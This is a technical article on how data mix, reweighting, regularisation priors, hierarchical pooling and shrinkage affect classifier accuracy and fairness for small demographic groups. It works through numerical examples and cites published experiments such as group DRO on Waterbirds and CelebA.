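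| Data | Largest effect | Sex or gender | Race | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 3.4 (X-ray view) | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Skin lesions | 12.9 (source of the image) | 5.8 | – | −1.0 |
| Online comments | 9.4 (mentions sexual orientation) | 2.3 | 3.7 | 0.8 |

The comments are grouped by what they mention. On the chest X-rays, a model fine-tuned only on men was about as accurate for women as one fine-tuned only on women. But its initial training data included women, so a 0% share of women in the fine-tuning data does not mean that the model had no data on them.

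Alloula and colleagues examined three common explanations for why some groups benefit more than others: the group was rare in the initial training data, the model was initially bad at classifying it, or its share of positives was unusual. None held across all the datasets, but the last two were strongly correlated with the effect in the online comments (0.93 and −0.95).

Alloula and colleagues explain how a group's error responds to added data by how differently the model represents the groups. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the last layer uses these numbers to separate positives from negatives. If sick men and sick women have similar representations, and healthy men and healthy women do too, then a boundary learned from men also works for women. Alloula and colleagues measure the separation between groups by the total variation distance,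 which is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability that a representation falls in any given region. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

They derive a bound for models that share the same representations. If the distance between the groups is at most ε among both positives and negatives, a different training mix can change a group's accuracy by at most

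2ε + the change in overall accuracy

If ε = 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by one percentage point, the group's accuracy can change by at most five points. The bound holds for balanced accuracy, but it holds for ordinary accuracy only if the groups also have the same share of positives. Suppose half of all people are positive but only 10% of one group are, and the representations carry no information about the group. Switching from a classifier that always answers "yes" to one that always answers "no" leaves overall accuracy at 50% but raises that group's accuracy from 10% to 90%.

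The bound shows that groups close together in the model are insensitive to the data mix. The evidence that distant groups are sensitive to it is only empirical. In two large radiology models, the correlation between separation and sensitivity ranged from 0.60 to 0.95. Balancing the fine-tuning data by X-ray view or procedure improved average group accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by sex or race did little. A developer could therefore measure the separation before paying for new data. The measurement is least reliable for small groups, where it is most needed, because their estimated distance is noisy and biased upwards.

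In the two-term law, s is near zero for a group that gains nothing from a larger share. Alloula and colleagues tried to fit the law to men and women in the X-ray data but got meaningless constants, including a multiplier of 3,137 with a standard deviation of 13,746.

### Representative data and remaining gaps

A dataset that mirrors the population need not produce equal errors either. Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, derive the expected gap for classifiers that use a single score and a threshold:

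expected gap = √(2/π) × (σ₀/√n₀ − σ₁/√n₁)

where σ₀ and σ₁ measure how noisy the labels are in each group. The gap is zero when n₀/n₁ = σ₀²/σ₁², so a group with twice the noise needs four times as many rows, whatever its share of the population. Even this is optimistic. The formula gives no gap when both groups are very large, so it must leave out the errors that noisy labels cause even with a perfect threshold.

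Borza and colleagues then varied the mix of groups in real data. Among intensive-care patients, some mix of older and younger patients gave both age groups the same AUC, but no mix did so for ethnicity or gender. In the Adult dataset, changing a group's share made little difference unless one group was almost entirely absent. Using a more complex model helped more. With gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees built one after another, deeper trees and more steps generally narrowed the gap in true positive rate between men and women at any mix, and tended to raise overall accuracy. This suggests that part of the gap was bias from a model too simple for the task. However, *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) shows mathematically that some differences in test error between groups persist as a model gains parameters.

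How a collector changes the mix can also matter. When Borza and colleagues had to choose whole hospitals instead of individual patients, raising one group's share above its share of the test data made the classifier worse for every group. This happened for both ethnicity and gender. Choosing hospitals by their demographics probably also changed much else about the patients.

### Weights and copies in place of data

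A developer who can't collect more rows from a small group can give the existing ones more weight or copy them (oversampling). With tabular foundation models, the developer can instead balance the groups in the context. These methods increase the group's influence on the classifier but add no information about the group.

Suppose a group is 10% of the population but supplies only ten of 1,000 training rows. Giving each of the ten a weight of 11 makes the overall error reflect the population, because they then count as 110 rows out of 1,100. If individual losses vary equally in both groups, this weighted error is as uncertain as an unweighted one from 550 rows collected in the right proportions. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the weights are inversely proportional to the standard deviation of each group's losses, some other combination of group proportions and weights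 gives the same expected overall error with less variance.

In the experiments, weighting helped most when one group was almost absent, and it helped less as the mix of groups approached the best one. It had little effect on the random forests for the Adult and online-course datasets, and it increased the loss for book reviews. On the two image datasets, a method that directly minimises the worst group's loss reduced group losses more than oversampling did.

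Weighting can substantially change the results when one model must fit groups that follow different patterns. Suppose a feature has a slope of 1 in the majority and 0 in a minority of 10%, and is distributed the same way in both. A linear model without group membership as an input will have a slope of about 0.9. Giving the groups equal total weight changes the slope to 0.5. This lowers the squared error of the slope from 0.81 to 0.25 for the minority and raises it from 0.01 to 0.25 for the majority. If both groups had the same slope, extra weight on a few rows would only make the estimate less stable.

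Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, tested weighting, oversampling and two ways of creating artificial patients: SMOTE, which interpolates between real patients, and CTGAN, which uses a neural network. In simulations for a study of heart failure, they generated 5,000 training cases from two groups, with 1,000 runs for each setting. The classifiers did not have group membership as a feature. When the features predicted the outcome in the same way in both groups, all four methods only added noise. When the relation differed, weighting, oversampling and SMOTE raised the AUC for the underrepresented group, while CTGAN had much less effect. The true positive rate improved less consistently.

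They then trained classifiers on records from a Boston hospital or from Stanford to predict deaths among patients hospitalised with heart failure, and tested them on later Stanford records. No method consistently raised the AUC within groups, and some lowered it. With random forests trained on Stanford data, weighting and oversampling improved the precision and true positive rate of some groups by up to 15 points, but results varied widely with the classifier and the decision threshold.

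The Boston records include 29,614 hospitalisations of White patients and 45 of Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients, and about six of those 45 ended in death. Oversampling the smaller group to match the number of White patients' records repeats each of the 45 roughly 660 times, but the classifier still has only about six deaths from which to learn who in this group is at risk.

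## What a prior does to predictions for a small group

A classifier trained on data with only six recorded deaths from a group must still predict a risk for each of the group's members. In a regularised or Bayesian model, the prior supplies information that the group's own rows can't. Its effect depends on the value it moves the predictions towards and on how many rows the group needs to outweigh it.

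### How a penalty becomes a prior

L2 regularisation amounts to a normal prior on the weights, as noted earlier. Negative logarithms show why, because they turn the product in Bayes' rule into a sum:

−log posterior = −log likelihood − log prior + constant

If each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance τ², its density is proportional to exp(−w²/2τ²), so

−log prior = (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²) / (2τ²) + constant

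This is the L2 penalty with λ = 1/(2τ²), and adding it to the negative log-likelihood for yes-or-no outcomes gives L2-regularised logistic regression. For example, a penalty of λ = 2 corresponds to τ = 0.5, which makes weights beyond ±1 unlikely before any data are seen. *Better prediction by use of co-data* (2014) uses this equivalence to estimate from the data a different penalty for each set of features.

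The equivalence holds for the total error over all rows. Some programs minimise the average error per row instead, and a fixed λ then corresponds to a prior that strengthens in proportion to the size of the dataset, so its influence does not fade as rows are added. Regularised models also use only the most probable set of weights, whereas a fully Bayesian model averages its predictions over all plausible sets. Their predictions can differ considerably when there is little data.

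*LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) points out that the standard penalty pulls every weight toward zero, but that a developer can choose another target, and the penalty may then make weights larger. For a feature that records group membership, a weight of zero means that the group's members get the same prediction as people outside the group whose other features are the same.

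In an example model, the large group has a positive rate of 0.30, or log-odds of −0.85, and members of a small group get an extra weight g added to their log-odds. Five of the ten people in the small group are positive. Without a penalty on g, g is 0.85 and the small group's predicted rate is 0.50. With a penalty of strength λ = 2, g falls to 0.32 and the predicted rate falls to 0.37. If the small group had 200 people and 100 were positive, the same penalty would give a predicted rate of 0.48.

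### Separate, pooled and hierarchical models

Developers can combine the groups' data in three basic ways:

- separate models: log-odds = a_g + w_g·x
- one pooled model: log-odds = a + w·x
- a hierarchical model: log-odds = a + a_g + (w + d_g)·x, with priors centred on zero for a_g and d_g

Here x contains a person's features, and the subscript g marks terms that differ between groups.

In a separate model, a strong penalty removes the effect of every feature. The model then predicts the group's average rate for everyone in it or, if the penalty also covers the intercept a_g, a probability of 0.5. In a pooled model, rows from other groups pull the small group's predictions towards the majority's pattern even without a prior. This pull depends on the group's share of the data, so a larger dataset with the same mix doesn't weaken it. In a hierarchical model, the prior pulls the group's weights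 towards the shared weights w, and this pull weakens as the group gains rows.

A hypothetical linear example shows the difference. A feature has a slope of 1.0 in the large group and 0.4 in a small group that makes up a tenth of the rows. The feature and the noise both have a variance of 1. The prior has a standard deviation of 0.5 and applies either to the small group's slope or to the difference between the two groups' slopes. The calculation treats the large group's slope as known.

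| Design | Pulls the small group's slope towards | Average slope, 10 rows from the group | Average slope, 200 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Pooled | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Hierarchical | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

With ten rows, the separate model's estimate is closer on average to the small group's true slope than the hierarchical model's, because the true slope of 0.4 is nearer to 0 than to 1.0. If the true slope were 0.9, the separate model's estimate would average 0.64 and the hierarchical model's 0.93. Chance error is the same in both models, so the better choice depends on whether the group's true slope is closer to the majority's or to 0, where the feature is useless.

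In *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups*, Smolyak, Paulson and Bjarnadóttir (2024) compared such designs on simulated groups of 300 and 100 people. Ten of the 30 features affected the outcome, and three of those had a larger effect in the small group. A pooled model with a group indicator did poorly for the small group because it could only shift that group's average, and separate models had too little data. A combined model, with shared weights and group-specific departures from them, did best. Separate models came to match it as more weights differed between the groups, and the group indicator was enough when none did. The combined model also predicted hospital stays best for 200 injury patients trained alongside 2,000 respiratory patients. Those groups differ by diagnosis, so the result is weak evidence of how much weights differ by sex or race.

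Smolyak and colleagues made each group count equally in total and gave each its own penalty, because they expected a single penalty to remove weights that matter only to the small group. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) addresses a related problem in estimating the achievement of small groups of students, such as Black students with special educational needs in one US state. Its model estimates separately how much each weight varies between states, because a single measure of variation could make the states' values for a weight too similar when they differ greatly.

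A hierarchical model pulls each group's estimate towards a common value, which is also estimated from the data, with less weight on noisy groups. Fairall and Glinnan (2026) give the formula for normal distributions in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*. If group rates vary around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a group of 1,000 people counts about three times as much towards the common mean as a group of ten, compared with a hundred times as much in a pooled average over rows. For a group absent from the training data, the model bases its prediction on the common values alone. Partial pooling also can't correct a badly specified model (*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, 2026).

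A pooled model can widen the error gap between two groups even when they are equally large. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* divides the gap in a pooled linear model by the gap between two models trained separately, one for each group, and defines amplification as a ratio above 1. In the paper's theory and simulations, a well-chosen penalty or early stopping could avoid amplification.

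Separate and hierarchical models both use each person's group membership, which the law may forbid in some cases. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, note that US employers may not base hiring decisions on gender, but that avoiding such unequal treatment can make outcomes more unequal.

### Ten people against a prior worth twenty

A model without other features shows most clearly what a small group gains and loses. The prior rate is 0.30 with the weight of 20 people, and the group has ten people, K of them positive. By the Beta update used earlier for error rates, the predicted rate for the group's members is

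(6 + K) / 30

The next table compares this estimate with the raw rate K/10, and adds a group of 200 for comparison.

| True rate | People | Average estimate with the prior | Mean squared error, raw | Mean squared error, with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.024 | 0.043 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 0.48 | 0.00125 | 0.00136 |

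If the true rate is 0.50, the prior reduces the average error by about a sixth but makes the estimate too low in 99% of samples. The raw rate is too low in only 38% of samples and too high just as often. A bank that used the estimate with the prior to predict repayment would therefore underrate this group almost every time, even though its estimates would be closer to the truth on average. If the true rate is 0.60, the prior both increases the average error and makes underestimates more common.

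Fairall and Glinnan state exactly when shrinkage reduces the error for a particular group. If the group's own estimate has weight η and variance v, shrinkage helps when

(prior value − true value)² < v × (1 + η) / (1 − η)

Here η is 10/30, so the squared distance must be less than twice the variance of the raw rate. That holds for true rates between about 0.14 and 0.52. With 200 people the range narrows to 0.18–0.46, but a prior worth 20 people then makes little difference either way.

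Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, express a similar limit in terms of how unusual a group is. Shrinkage increases a group's error when its true value lies more than

√(2 + s²/τ²)

standard deviations from the mean of all groups, where s² is the variance of the group's raw estimate and τ² is the variance of the true values between groups. The prior in the example implies a standard deviation of 0.1 between groups. A rate of 0.50 is therefore two standard deviations above the mean and 0.60 is three, while the limit is about 2.1.

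Shrinkage usually reduces the average error over many groups, but this gain can disappear if the most unusual groups also have the noisiest estimates. Hull and Kolesár found signs of this pattern in school data from Charlotte, North Carolina, where the estimates for low-performing middle schools were the least precise. Demographic groups could easily show the same pattern, since a recently arrived immigrant community may be both small and unlike the rest of the population. Hull and Kolesár recommend letting the prior's mean and variance depend on the precision of the estimates, but estimating that dependence requires many groups.

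Choosing λ by cross-validation doesn't protect the unusual group either, because cross-validation picks the λ with the best average performance, and a group with 1% of the rows has almost no effect on that average.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects to regularisation for this reason, arguing that the information it discards is concentrated in small subgroups, which are disproportionately minority ones. The example only partly supports this objection, because discarding most of the evidence from ten people reduces the error over a wide range of true rates. The paper's own method makes no prediction when there is too little evidence about a subgroup to reach a chosen confidence level. This avoids imposing the majority's rate, but someone else must then decide the case.

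The improvement with 200 people also requires that their outcomes become known. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models firms that hire workers one at a time and predict skill with a separate L2-regularised regression for each group. The groups are equally skilled, but firms observe the skill only of people they hire. If the first few minority workers happen to do badly, firms stop hiring from the minority and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. The expected loss from poor hiring grows in proportion to the number of hires when the groups differ in size, but only with roughly the square root of that number when they are equally large. Komiyama and Noda propose a hiring subsidy that ends once firms have enough data.

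### Statistical discrimination

Economists have studied a similar kind of shrinkage since the 1970s under the name of statistical discrimination, which means unequal treatment by a decision-maker who has no prejudice and reasons correctly from group data. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, sets out the model that Edmund Phelps published in 1972. An employer sees a noisy signal of each applicant's productivity, such as a test score, and knows the applicant's group. With normal distributions, the best estimate is

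expected productivity = w × signal + (1 − w) × group mean

w = σ² / (σ² + s²)

where σ² is the variance of true productivity within the group and s² is the variance of the noise. The noisier the signal, the more the employer relies on the group mean.

Suppose two groups have the same distribution of productivity, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The noise in the signal has a standard deviation of 5 in group A and 10 in group B, so w, the weight on the signal, is 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. An applicant with a signal of 70 gets an estimate of 66 in group A and 60 in group B. With a signal of 30, the estimates are 34 and 40, so the weakest applicants in group B benefit. On average, the estimate for someone with true productivity a is too low by (1 − w)(a − 50), so the strongest members of the noisier group lose most.

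Scarce training data can create such a difference in noise. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) write that judgements of a group's members can be noisier because the decision maker has little experience with the group, and that the equivalent for an algorithm is having less data. The analogy fits best when each group has its own model, because a strong penalty then shrinks the features' weights and pulls predictions toward the group's average. In a hierarchical model, the shared weights preserve the features' effects, and the main danger is that those effects are wrong for the group.

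Scholars disagree about whether Phelps's model describes discrimination. The estimates average 50 in both groups, so if pay equals expected productivity, average pay is equal too. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain argued in 1977 that the model "does not constitute economic discrimination, statistical or otherwise". They reserved the term for cases where equally productive groups receive different average pay. Others look at individuals and count it as discrimination when two people with the same signal receive different pay because of their groups.

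Aigner and Cain noted that a group difference returns when pay doesn't rise linearly with expected productivity. If pay rises ever more steeply, the group with the more accurate signal earns more on average. A hiring cut-off is also non-linear, because an applicant just below it gets nothing. The following table applies a cut-off of 60 to the two invented groups, first to the raw signals and then to the shrunk estimates. The true positive rate is the share selected among people whose true productivity exceeds 60.

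| | Raw, A | Raw, B | Shrunk, A | Shrunk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share selected | 19% | 24% | 13% | 8% |
| True positive rate | 78% | 68% | 64% | 33% |
| False positive rate | 7% | 16% | 4% | 3% |
| Average productivity of those selected | 62.9 | 59.2 | 64.5 | 63.2 |

With shrinkage, a highly productive applicant from group B is about half as likely to be hired as one from group A, although the average estimates are identical. A classifier that makes yes-or-no decisions can therefore have a large equal opportunity gap even when the average estimates are equal.

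Hull and Kolesár reply that dropping shrinkage creates the opposite unfairness, because noisy units are then more likely to be selected. In the raw columns, for example, group B has the higher selection rate, and its selected members are less productive on average than group A's. Emelianov and colleagues prove that selecting on raw estimates favours the noisier group when fewer than half of all candidates are chosen and disfavours it when more than half are. They also prove that requiring equal selection rates then increases the average quality of the people selected.

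The reply is correct about selection rates but not about true positive rates. Even with raw signals, highly productive applicants from group B are selected less often than those from group A, and shrinkage widens this gap from 10 to 31 percentage points. Most of the extra group B applicants selected under the raw rule pass the cut-off only because of noise. Hull and Kolesár suggest that a policymaker who cares about such differences should keep the shrunk estimates and add a penalty for unequal selection or true positive rates to the objective. The cut-off then depends on how noisy an estimate is. If noise depends on the group, each group has a different cut-off, which raises the legal difficulty that Patty and Penn describe.

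More precise information about the group is a way out of this choice. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, extends the argument to groups with different averages. Among people with true ability a, the expected score is

γ × a + (1 − γ) × group mean

where γ is the share of the variation in ability that the score captures. With γ = 0.5 and group means of 50 and 40, two people whose ability is 60 can expect scores of 55 and 50. This happens even if the lender never sees group membership, as long as the financial data account for the difference between the means.

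Reich illustrates this by using assets, debt and income from a US Census survey to predict whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. Among those who paid, people without education beyond high school were less likely to be classed as creditworthy than people with more education. Reich proves that the group with the lower average can match the other's true positive rate only if its members are over-represented among the positive predictions or if predictions about them are more accurate. Making those predictions more accurate requires more data about applicants from that group, whereas a stronger prior would pull the predictions closer to the group's mean.

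### Fewer positive predictions and a smaller gap

Shrinkage can also make a classifier look fairer even when it has learned nothing new about the small group. Most classifiers predict "yes" when the predicted probability exceeds 0.5. If positives are a minority overall, shrinkage towards the overall rate moves some people's probabilities from just above this threshold to just below it.

In another invented example, group B makes up a tenth of the data, and the overall rate of positives is about 0.35. The raw probabilities are correct, and shrinkage moves each one halfway to 0.35.

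| Raw probability | After shrinkage | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.625 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.60 | 0.475 | 20% | 15% |
| 0.10 | 0.225 | 60% | 80% |

People with a raw probability of 0.60 lose their positive prediction, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share predicted positive, before | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Share predicted positive, after | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
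| True positive rate, before | 0.833 | 0.628 | 0.205 |
| True positive rate, after | 0.500 | 0.209 | 0.291 |

The demographic parity gap narrows by a quarter because group A loses more positive predictions than group B. But the classifier now misses two-thirds of the positives it used to recognise in group B, and the equal opportunity gap widens. An auditor who divided the selection rates instead of subtracting them would see group B's rate fall from a half to a quarter of group A's. With different numbers, the demographic parity gap could widen or the equal opportunity gap could narrow, so the full set of rates is needed to judge the effect of shrinkage.

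The drop in positive predictions occurs in real classifiers. For *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, Cunningham and Delany (2020) trained boosted trees on the Adult data. When they used only five trees, which restrains the fit much as a penalty does, the model predicted a high income for 6% of women, although 11% had one. Its accuracy was 85%, compared with 86% for 50 trees, so a developer checking only accuracy would hardly have noticed the missing positive predictions. *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning* (2021) also links excessive regularisation to too few predictions of the rarer outcome, and finds that the shortfall grows as a group becomes more underrepresented.

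On the COMPAS data, Cunningham and Delany found that a decision tree with 30 end points was more accurate than one with over 1,300, but the smaller tree underestimated reoffending by white defendants more severely. Defendants benefit when they are not predicted to reoffend, so here the same statistical effect favours the group instead of harming it.

Shrinkage has the opposite effect when positives are the majority. About 70% of the borrowers in German Credit are good risks, so shrinking predictions towards that rate lifts borderline applicants over the 0.5 threshold and increases approvals, including those of people who won't repay. If a lender instead approves a fixed share of applicants, shrinking every prediction by the same proportion towards the same value doesn't change who is approved, because the applicants' ranking stays the same. Shrinkage then affects approvals only if it is stronger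 for one group or moves the groups towards different values.

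## Tests of regularised and Bayesian classifiers on small groups

The examples of shrinkage so far are simple enough to work out by hand. In experiments with neural networks, the same penalty has eliminated most of the correct predictions for a small group under one training objective and greatly helped that group under another.

### One penalty, two objectives

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained image classifiers on tasks where a misleading feature usually accompanies the correct label. In CelebA, the classifier must recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Women make up 94% of the blond people, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In Waterbirds, the classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training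 images show a waterbird on land. Each group in these benchmarks is defined by the label and another feature, so the accuracy for blond men is the true positive rate for men.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Worst-group training, also called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. With an L2 penalty of strength λ, the two objectives are

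ordinary: (n₁/n) L₁ + (n₂/n) L₂ + … + λ (w₁² + w₂² + …)

worst-group: max(L₁, L₂, …) + λ (w₁² + w₂² + …)

where L₁ is the average loss in group 1 and n₁ is the number of its images. The weak penalty in the table is the network's default of λ = 0.0001, the nearest these image experiments come to no penalty. The strong one is 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The figures are accuracies for the worst group.

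| Objective and penalty | Waterbirds, training | Waterbirds, test | CelebA, training | CelebA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, weak | 100.0% | 60.0% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong | 35.7% | 21.3% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Worst-group, weak | 100.0% | 76.9% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group, strong | 97.5% | 84.6% | 93.4% | 86.7% |

With the weak penalty, the networks classify almost every training image correctly. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so it matters little whether training minimises the average or the maximum. The choice made no difference on CelebA, though worst-group training gained 17 points on Waterbirds. The networks still make errors on new images because they have memorised the few blond men in the training set without learning to recognise others.

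The strong penalty prevents a perfect fit, so the model must misclassify some training images. Under the ordinary objective, misclassifying the smallest group raises the loss least, since getting every waterbird on land wrong adds only 1.2 percentage points to the average error. Those same errors would raise the worst-group objective most. The penalty also brings test accuracy closer to training accuracy, and for worst-group training on CelebA it shrank the gap from 59 points to 7. A strong penalty therefore helps a small group only if training has first fitted that group well.

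The standard errors that Sagawa and colleagues report elsewhere imply that the CelebA test set has about 180 blond men. The fall in accuracy on this group from 41.1% to 37.8% under ordinary training therefore amounts to about six more men misclassified, which could be chance. The fall on Waterbirds is far too large to be chance. On CelebA, the strong penalty also raised the average accuracy of ordinary training from 94.8% to 95.8%, so a developer who tuned the penalty by average accuracy would have chosen the strong one.

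Stopping training early had a similar effect. Under ordinary training, it lowered the worst group's accuracy to 6.7% on Waterbirds and 25.0% on CelebA, while worst-group training reached 86.0% and 88.3%. On MultiNLI, a language task in which negations such as "never" are the misleading feature, the worst group's accuracy with early stopping was 66.0% under ordinary training and 77.7% under worst-group training. A stronger L2 penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

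Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant chosen on validation data. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,498, so training gives more weight to the small group. On Waterbirds, the worst group's accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy rose by about one point.

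Later work narrowed the gap between ordinary training and worst-group training. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 combinations of learning rate, penalty and batch size for each method, and kept the combination and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 87.1% and 86.9% for worst-group training. The very low 2019 figures therefore depend partly on the training settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training fell by an average of 15.6 points across four benchmarks, so developers need group labels for tuning even if training doesn't use them.

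Discarding data also worked on Waterbirds. Idrissi and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 224 of the 4,795 images, and ordinary training on these reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group training beat every other method by more than eight points.

### A penalty on the last layer

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Views Can Be Deceiving* that a penalty can help the worst group under the ordinary objective. They first trained a network on unlabelled images to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same picture. They then froze the network and fitted a logistic regression to its output (a linear probe) with no penalty, an L2 penalty, or an L1 penalty, which uses the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares.

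| Dataset | Average, no penalty | Worst group, no penalty | Worst group, L1 | Worst group, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 78.5% | 66.1% | 77.5% | 76.7% |
| Coloured digits | 80.5% | 76.3% | 78.9% | 81.3% |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 54.2% | 41.8% | 48.1% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 with coloured lines | 69.3% | 41.1% | 45.1% | 49.0% |
| Waterbirds | 52.0% | 47.4% | 47.5% | 47.2% |

The main difference from the 2019 experiment is that Hamidieh and colleagues fitted the probe to equal numbers of images from each group. Misclassifying every blond man would therefore add 25 percentage points to the training error instead of 0.9. With the ordinary objective, misclassifying all of any one group would now raise the training loss substantially.

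The penalty also served a different purpose, because it applied only to the last layer. The CelebA network turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, and four groups of 1,387 make only 5,548 pictures, so an unpenalised probe can easily fit coincidences. Adding the penalty raised average accuracy as well, to about 82%. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that minority examples add most to the probe's variance. That is possible, but the probe's training groups were equal in size, so any such imbalance must come from the frozen network. They give no error margins for these figures. If the worst group in CelebA is the 180 blond men, the standard error of its accuracy is about 3.5 points, so its 11-point gain is probably real.

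On Waterbirds, the average accuracy of 52% is barely better than guessing between two answers. The frozen network was trained from random weights on fewer than 5,000 photographs. Its output contained almost no information that a linear model could use to identify the kind of bird, and no penalty can add that information. Other researchers have reached 93% by refitting only the last layer of a network first trained on a much larger image collection, so the task itself isn't the obstacle.

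### Priors that contain information about groups

An L2 penalty treats all weights alike, but a prior can also favour weights that work well for small groups. Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, build such a prior from a small dataset with group labels. A set of weights gets a prior probability proportional to

exp(−λ × loss on the labelled set)

multiplied by the usual normal prior, with rare groups weighted up in the loss. Taking negative logarithms, as for the L2 penalty, gives the quantity to minimise:

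training loss + (τ/2) × squared distance of the weights from μ + λ × loss on the labelled set

where μ is the mean of the normal prior and τ sets its strength. Rudner and colleagues add one refinement. They calculate the last term after shifting the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss most, which favours solutions that small changes to the weights don't spoil. These are the worst-group accuracies they report:

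| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Worst-group training | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Last layer refitted on balanced labelled data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| Group-aware prior, last layer only | 93.2% | 90.2% | 74.3% |
| Group-aware prior, all layers | 93.8% | 90.2% | 77.8% |

Part of the large gain over ordinary training comes from extra data. The labelled set for Waterbirds has 1,199 images with balanced backgrounds, and 85% of them are used for the prior. If waterbirds are as common there as in the training set, about 120 of the images used for the prior show waterbirds on land, twice as many as in the training data. Refitting the last layer is a fairer comparison because it uses the same labelled set. The group-aware prior scored 0.3 and 1.9 points higher than that method on the two image tasks and 0.4 points lower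 on MultiNLI.

On CelebA, leaving out the shift in the weights lowered the worst group's accuracy from 90.2% to 83.2% and raised average accuracy from 91.7% to 94.1%. On the other two tasks, it changed the worst group's accuracy by half a percentage point or less.

Rudner and colleagues use only the most probable weights and leave averaging over the posterior to future work, so their results provide little evidence about whether Bayesian averaging protects small groups. The results do show that a prior can protect a group if someone has first collected examples from it and weighted them heavily enough.

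Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures*, come closer to partial pooling. They estimate a separate posterior for each group, over the model's weights and the importance of each training row, and pull these posteriors towards a common central distribution. Every group counts equally in defining the centre, so a large group can't dominate it by size alone. They report better fairness and accuracy than competing methods on benchmark datasets. But the method also needs a small dataset whose labels are free of group bias, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the common centre.

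### Averaging over many networks

Bayesian neural networks average their predictions over many plausible sets of weights, which might reduce overfitting on small groups. *Individual Fairness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) found them consistently fairer than networks with a single set of weights, but it measured fairness between individuals, as the largest possible change in output between two similar people. A classifier that answered "no" for everybody would satisfy this criterion perfectly and still miss every positive case in the small group.

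*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) divides its results by group. On the census income task, it measured the uncertainty of predictions with a Bayesian network and with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and records how much the output varies. By both measures, high-earning women, the smallest of the four groups formed by sex and income, had the largest share of very uncertain predictions. Scarce data would produce this pattern, but so would a group whose features fit both outcomes. In either case, the uncertainty can help identify predictions that need checking, but measuring it doesn't make them more accurate.

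The most direct evidence on error gaps comes from deep ensembles, which average the predicted probabilities of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Researchers often use them to approximate the posterior predictive distribution. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, trained 1,000 networks on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, and compared ensembles of ten networks with their average member. The table gives some of the changes in percentage points. A positive change in a gap means the ensemble was less equal across groups than its average member.

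| Prediction and groups | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, by gender (FairFace) | +2.2 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| Gender, by age (FairFace) | +1.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Age, by gender (UTKFace) | +1.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Race, by age (UTKFace) | +2.1 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| Healthy X-ray, by age (CheXpert) | +0.5 (AUC) | +0.1 | +0.8 |

The ensemble was always more accurate, but often less equal between groups. In the first row, the true positive rate rose for men and stayed the same for women, which widened the equal opportunity gap. The false positive rate fell for both, and by more for women, so the ensemble still made fewer errors for both sexes.

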